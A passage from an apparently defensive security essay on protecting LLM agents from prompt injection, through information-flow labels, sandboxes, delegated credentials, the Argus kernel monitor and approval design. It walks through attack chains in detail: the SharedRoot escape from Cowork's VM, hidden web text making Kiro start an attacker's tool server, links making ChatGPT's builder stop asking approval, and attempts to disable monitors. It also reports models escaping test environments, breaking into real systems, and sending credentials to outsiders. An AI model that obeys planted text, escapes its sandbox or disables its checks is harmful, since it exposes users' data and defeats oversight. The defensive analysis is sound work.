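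AgentSys and AgentVisor handle such tasks more easily because they use a model to judge whether an action fits the request, but an attacker may be able to fool that model. For a reversible action, such as drafting a reply, the flexibility is probably worth the risk. For making payments or sending data outside the firm, a fixed rule is safer, even if a person has to finish some of the work.

### Who writes the policies?

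Someone has to decide which data to trust and what each tool may do with it. In a passage that Willison quotes, the DeepMind researchers list as a limitation of CaMeL that users must "codify and specify security policies and maintain them". Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can do this well.

Policies for each tool are more manageable than policies for each task. Costa and colleagues covered 27 AgentDojo tools with three general policies, so a software company could supply sensible defaults. Labels are harder to supply because they depend on each firm's data. For example, FIDES used an email's sender and recipients to infer who could read it, although one of them might have shared it more widely. The order record in the invoice example is trustworthy only if suppliers can't write to it, but many firms let suppliers update their own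 entries.

A policy that is too strict is also risky. If the assistant asks the clerk to approve every new address, the clerk may start approving them without looking and let through an attack that the policy was meant to stop.

### Leaks that labels miss

Labels follow data from one value to another, but a program can also reveal a secret through whether it runs a particular step. Suppose a program sets a note to "no", changes it to "yes" if the firm is investigating a certain supplier, and then emails the note to someone outside. If there is an investigation, the interpreter can mark the new "yes" as secret and block the email. If there isn't, the note stays "no" and keeps its public label, so the email goes out and the recipient learns that there is no investigation.

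*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a leak of this kind in CaMeL's tracking, on the branch that a program doesn't take. It describes a second leak in the ordinary code that surrounds the interpreter and retries when a plan fails. That code doesn't track labels, so whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal secret information. CaMeL's developers had demonstrated two such side channels against their own system.

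CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels anything that depends on a branch. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares defences using machine-checked definitions. It confirms that labels on data alone aren't enough for every plan, but it does not model the strict mode. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features CaMeL inherits from Python, such as the way errors redirect a program, make strong guarantees hard to prove.

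FIDES doesn't claim to stop these leaks. Its formal guarantee covers direct flows of secret data, but not what an observer could infer from timing or the order of tool calls. Costa and colleagues argue that full protection would forbid nearly every outwardly visible action once an agent had read anything secret. The compromise seems reasonable for bank details, which would take many small leaks to reconstruct, but less so when the secret is a single fact, such as whether the firm is investigating a supplier.

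CaMeL and FIDES also trust the user, the planning model and the tool descriptions, so their labels would not stop a poisoned tool description or, in a team of agents, boundary laundering. Their checks work only if every action passes through them. A tool with its own credentials and network access can bypass the interpreter, and the operating system has to prevent that.

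## How can processes, permissions and identities be kept apart?

If a hostile invoice exploits a flaw in the document reader's PDF software and runs its own code, that code can bypass the permission checks in CaMeL's interpreter. The damage then depends on which files the code can open, which addresses it can contact and which credentials it can find. The operating system, the network and the firm's other services can limit all three, whether or not the model has been misled.

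### Containers and small virtual machines

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files and the network, but it shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an intruder normally has to break through one more layer to reach the host.

Anthropic uses both. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, code that Claude runs in the web chat runs in a hardened container on the company's servers, and its files last only for the session. Claude Code runs on a programmer's own computer in a lighter sandbox that allows writing only in the project folder and blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant for office work, was designed around a full virtual machine because its users can't be expected to judge technical commands.

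In the office assistant, a separate container for the document reader would keep hostile code away from the orchestrator's memory and the clerk's other files. It would not stop hostile content in the reader's report, because the report has to leave the container for the assistant to work.

The wall can also have a hole in it. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that Cowork's virtual machine could see the folder the user had selected and a settings folder, and nothing else on the host. On 23 July, the company Accomplish AI disclosed an attack called SharedRoot that got round this. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes the steps:

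1. The virtual machine had a writable connection to the Mac's whole file system, which only its administrator account, root, could use.
2. The agent ran as an ordinary user, but a flaw in the machine's Linux kernel let it become root.
3. As root, it could read and write whatever the logged-in Mac user could, including login keys and cloud credentials.

The researchers started the escape with one short message of their own. This showed that the boundary could fail, but not that a stranger's document would make an agent attack it. They estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. SOCRadar, a security company, found no confirmed use of the attack by criminals.

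Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not fix the local flaw directly. The next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, and Anthropic says each cloud session gets a temporary sandbox on its servers. This puts most users' computers out of reach, but The Next Web reports that anyone who still runs Cowork locally remains exposed unless they harden the set-up themselves. I would not call the move to the cloud a repair, since the local mode is still available.

 

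Earlier that month another company, Armadin, had described an attack on Cowork for Windows that gained root inside the virtual machine and switched off its network limits. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that Anthropic said this was not a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. That objection is reasonable up to a point, since someone who can already run programs on the user's computer has less need of the assistant, but the attack could still help them hide.

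A sandbox also doesn't protect anything the developer leaves outside it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that Cowork's browser runs outside the sandbox and uses the user's own logged-in sessions. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how the company's researchers exploited weak isolation in several browsers with built-in agents to leak data from one website to another.

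Developers should expect attackers to look hard for such gaps. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet during security tests and broke into the real systems of three organisations. It also recounts how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Developers must therefore plan isolation against attackers who have models like these.

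### Limits on outgoing traffic

Stolen data is of little use to an outsider until it leaves the system, so a firm can let an agent contact only the addresses on an approved list. The firm can enforce this list with a proxy, a program that all traffic must pass through.

An internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026 shows why this separation is needed. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Its routine-looking steps included a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A detector of planted instructions had little to detect, because the request came from the user. Blocking the outside address or making the credentials file inaccessible to Claude would have prevented the leak in all 25 runs.

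Attackers can still send stolen data to an approved address. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's own servers, and an outside researcher exploited this with a file containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to that account, and the proxy let the traffic through because the destination was approved. Anthropic's new proxy also checks whose session the request belongs to, and rejects any key except the one issued to that virtual machine.

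The office assistant has the same problem with email. Its mail sender must contact the firm's mail server, which will deliver to anybody. Messages to the finance manager and the supplier both go through that server, so filtering by network address can't separate them, and the mail server itself has to check the recipient.

### Credentials out of reach, and a role for each agent

Agents often hold credentials by accident. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* found that programs started by Amazon Q's code-editor extension inherited the user's entire environment, which for a cloud developer usually includes working AWS keys. Any hostile program among them could have copied the keys and used them elsewhere.

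A safer arrangement keeps the credential in a separate program outside the sandbox. The agent sends its database request to that program, which then adds the password. Cowork's design keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine only a limited token for the session. SharedRoot shows that this protection depends on the virtual machine staying isolated from the host, because some of the keys it reached were in ordinary files on the Mac.

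An agent can misuse a service even if the password is hidden from it. A hijacked database agent could still request every supplier's bank details, and the outside program would supply the password as usual. Each agent therefore needs its own role, with permissions that the service checks. AgentCorruption spread because agents shared one broad role. With separate roles, the document reader could open invoices but not query the database, and the database agent could not send mail.

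### Acting with the user's rights

An agent's role limits what it may ever do, but doesn't depend on who is asking. Many firms handle this badly by giving the assistant a service account, a single login with enough rights to serve every employee. A junior clerk's request then runs with access meant for the finance director, and the database's records show only that "the assistant" made the query. This is the same problem as with Hardy's compiler, where one program used its authority on behalf of several parties.

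With delegated identity, the agent acts for a particular user and holds no more than that user's rights. At each handover, the system cuts those rights down to what the next task needs:

R(child) = R(parent) ∩ N

Here R is a set of rights and N is the set needed for the task. The symbol ∩ means that the child gets only the rights that appear in both, so rights can shrink along the chain but never grow. The child's role can narrow them further. In practice, the child receives a signed token that lists the user, the agent, the permitted actions and an expiry time. The database or mail server checks this token on every call. Cai and colleagues' capability registry enforces a similar rule for tools.

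Suppose the clerk uploads an invoice, names the supplier, and asks the assistant to compare the invoice with the order and email a summary to the finance manager.

| Who | Rights |
|---|---|
| Clerk | Read all orders and supplier records, including bank details; open any invoice; send mail to anyone |
| Orchestrator | Read this invoice and this supplier's orders; send one email to the finance manager |
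| Document reader | Read this invoice |
| Database agent | Read this supplier's orders |
| Mail sender | Send one email to the finance manager |

If the invoice contains a hidden request for other suppliers' bank details, the database will refuse it, even if every agent in the chain has followed the attacker's instructions. Ordinary code should limit the orchestrator's rights based on the clerk's request, before any outside text arrives. If the orchestrator chooses its own rights after reading the invoice, the planted text may influence the choice.

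The supplier can still do harm with the rights that remain. For example, the mail sender may email the finance manager a false amount, as under FIDES. Some requests also need broad rights. If the clerk asks the assistant to check every supplier's bank details and write to those with missing entries, the assistant needs access to both the secrets and the outside addresses. The OMNI-LEAK attack similarly relied on a user who was allowed to read the private table. Delegation establishes whose rights an agent is using, but a stranger can still use text to control what the agent does with them. Information-flow labels address part of this problem.

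Anthropic considers it an open question whose permissions an agent should have when it runs at night with no user present. It suggests that the answer may be to give agents their own identities and also let them inherit some of a user's permissions.

### Checking actions in the kernel

A program has to make a system call, a request to the kernel, to open a file or send data. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) describes Argus, which checks an agent's actions at that point. Argus uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small checking programs inside the kernel, and needs no changes to the agent or the model.

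Argus follows the agent and every program the agent starts. It lets most actions through immediately, including reading files and writing in the project folder. It holds four kinds of action until it has approved them: sending data over the network, changing files outside the project, deleting files that existed before the session, and stopping programs that don't belong to the agent.

To decide, Argus works out what the user asked for:

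1. It takes the task from what the user typed, and ignores web pages, tool results and the model's own words.
2. A language model lists the files and addresses that the task names, with the rights it gives on each. Ordinary code discards any entry that doesn't match the user's wording.
3. When the agent attempts one of the four kinds of action, Argus compares the target with the list, first by name and then by its true location, so that a shortcut to another file won't fool it.
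4. If neither matches, a second language model judges whether the action fits the task. It must approve with a confidence of at least 0.7.

Argus also marks any program that has read a password file or similar secret, and passes the mark to files and programs that receive data from it. A marked program may send data freely only to addresses that the user's request covers. When Argus rejects an action, it ends the program responsible but leaves the agent running so it can try another way. After ten such interventions, Argus shuts down the agent.

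Kashyap and colleagues built a benchmark of 126 attacks in which the agent ran real commands. They ran each attack five times and counted it as a success if it worked at least once.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, Argus | False alarms on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
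| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The paper's headline figure is that an average of 74.1 per cent of attacks failed with Argus. That includes attacks the models ignored by themselves, and the average without Argus was already about 45 per cent. Judging by the results for each group of attacks, most of the paper's totals leave out 15 attempts to shut Argus down, but GPT-5.1's total with Argus includes them. Without those 15, GPT-5.1's figure would be about 44 per cent.

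None of the attempts to shut Argus down succeeded. It was also good at stopping planted commands, which start unusual programs or contact strange addresses. It did much worse when the harmful action looked like ordinary work. With GPT-5.1, attacks planted in search results still succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Six attacks probed Argus's rules directly, and three of them worked against every model except Opus 4.7. That is a small sample, but these six attacks were the closest in the test to what a determined attacker would do.

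Argus appears to add little overhead. It took 21.2 milliseconds to attach to an agent, and the share of user tasks completed fell by 0.7 percentage points on average. Kashyap and colleagues do not report how long held actions waited for the second model's verdict, a delay that could matter in a task with many unfamiliar addresses. On GPT-5.1, CaMeL stopped slightly fewer attacks than Argus (54.8 per cent against 61.1) and completed far fewer tasks (77.0 per cent against 98.2).

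Argus is better suited to a coding agent on one Linux computer than to the office assistant. It can't connect events across agents that run as separate programs and exchange messages. It also isn't guaranteed to prevent harm done through permitted actions, such as writing a wrong figure in a file the user asked the agent to edit.

### What a person can approve

Many products leave the final decision to the user. Two disclosures from July 2026 show how an attacker can get past that step without persuading the user that a dangerous action is safe.

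The first concerned Kiro, AWS's AI code editor. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a test in which the user asked Kiro to fetch a web page and follow its instructions. Kiro asked for permission to fetch the page, and the user agreed. The page looked like ordinary documentation but contained tiny white text instructing Kiro to add a tool server to its configuration file. Kiro made the change without asking, then reloaded the file and started the server, which was the attacker's program.

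The user had approved one download. Kiro mentioned that it had written a file but did not show the contents. In some cases a warning appeared, but Kiro reloaded the file whatever the user answered. The attack worked within one or two attempts. Fishbein calls the request completely ordinary, which is a slight overstatement because the user told Kiro to follow whatever the page said. Still, nobody would take that instruction as consent to run a hidden program.

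Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* had already identified the same configuration file as an entry point for attackers when the product came out in 2025. Fishbein and a colleague reported their version in February 2026, and AWS told them in April that it had fixed the problem. AWS did not give the flaw a CVE number.

The second disclosure concerned ChatGPT's agent builder, which sets up agents from users' plain-language descriptions. Zenity Labs found that a link to the builder could contain such a description, and that the builder carried it out as soon as the page opened. One click by a logged-in user was enough to create an agent connected to the email and other services the user had already linked to ChatGPT. Sending email normally required approval each time, but the description in the link made the builder change this setting to "Never ask". The builder also published the agent and scheduled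 it to check the user's inbox every five minutes for new orders from the attacker.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on 8 June 2026, four days after Zenity reported it. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that the company removed the part of the link that carried the description and had detected no abuse.

In both products, the agent or builder could change the settings that determined what needed approval. Kashyap and colleagues cite a similar flaw from 2025, in which planted text made GitHub Copilot turn off its confirmations. The remedy is to keep such settings where the agent can't write to them and let only the user change them, through a control that neither a link nor a model can operate. Approval must also come before the action it covers. Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running material from a project folder before asking whether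 the user trusted the folder.

Even a working approval step depends on the user's attention. According to Anthropic's records, users accepted about 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but the company also found that people paid less attention as requests accumulated. Its sandbox cut the number of requests by 84 per cent, which may improve each decision more than a sterner warning would.

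A person who sees only a summary can approve the action it describes but can't confirm that the description is true. If a hijacked orchestrator wrote the line "Send the invoice summary to finance?" on the clerk's screen, the message could go to someone else after the clerk clicks yes. Ordinary code should take the recipient, the attachments and the full message from the actual request, show them to the clerk, and cancel the approval if any of them changes afterwards. The clerk can then spot a strange address. A wrong account number is harder to spot, because the clerk would need to compare it with a record that the supplier's invoice could not have altered.

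### Noticing and undoing a breach

Because a hijacked agent uses real permissions, its actions can look normal in a log. If the office assistant records only tool calls, an investigator will find a valid database query followed by a valid email. If it also records the messages between agents, the investigator can see that the request for bank details first appeared in the document reader's report. Code outside the agents should write these records to a store that the agents can't alter. The records should include the user, the token and the exact arguments of each call.

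Isolation can make monitoring harder. Anthropic acknowledges that Cowork's virtual machine shut out the security software that firms use to watch their computers, and it offers event logs that administrators can collect afterwards. In July 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance found that Cowork's activity was missing from all three of Anthropic's compliance records. The remaining export left out prompts and tool names by default, which protects confidential text but removes information an investigator would need to trace a planted instruction.

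Recording where data came from makes the clean-up possible. If every stored memory lists the documents and earlier memories it was based on, the firm can start from the hostile invoice and find everything derived from it, including later records like those Yang and colleagues traced.

For the office assistant, a recovery might go in this order:

1. Stop the running agents, including sub-agents with old copies of the context, and cancel their scheduled jobs.
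2. Revoke the session's tokens. Replace any longer-lived password or key that the agents could have read, because a thief can go on using it from another computer.
3. Restore configuration files, skills and tool lists from reviewed copies.
4. Rebuild memory from a copy made before the invoice arrived, and add later records only after checking them against their sources.

Cowork's session token helps with the second step, since an administrator can revoke it without locking out the user. The fourth step is the most disruptive, because the firm may lose months of useful notes if the invoice arrived long before anyone noticed the attack. The firm can't safely ask the old assistant to summarise those notes, because the summary could carry the planted text into the new memory. These steps also can't recall an email that has already been sent.

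Investigators also have to be careful where they keep evidence. When Anthropic's staff shared the prompt from their phishing exercise in the company's Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a distinctive string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.
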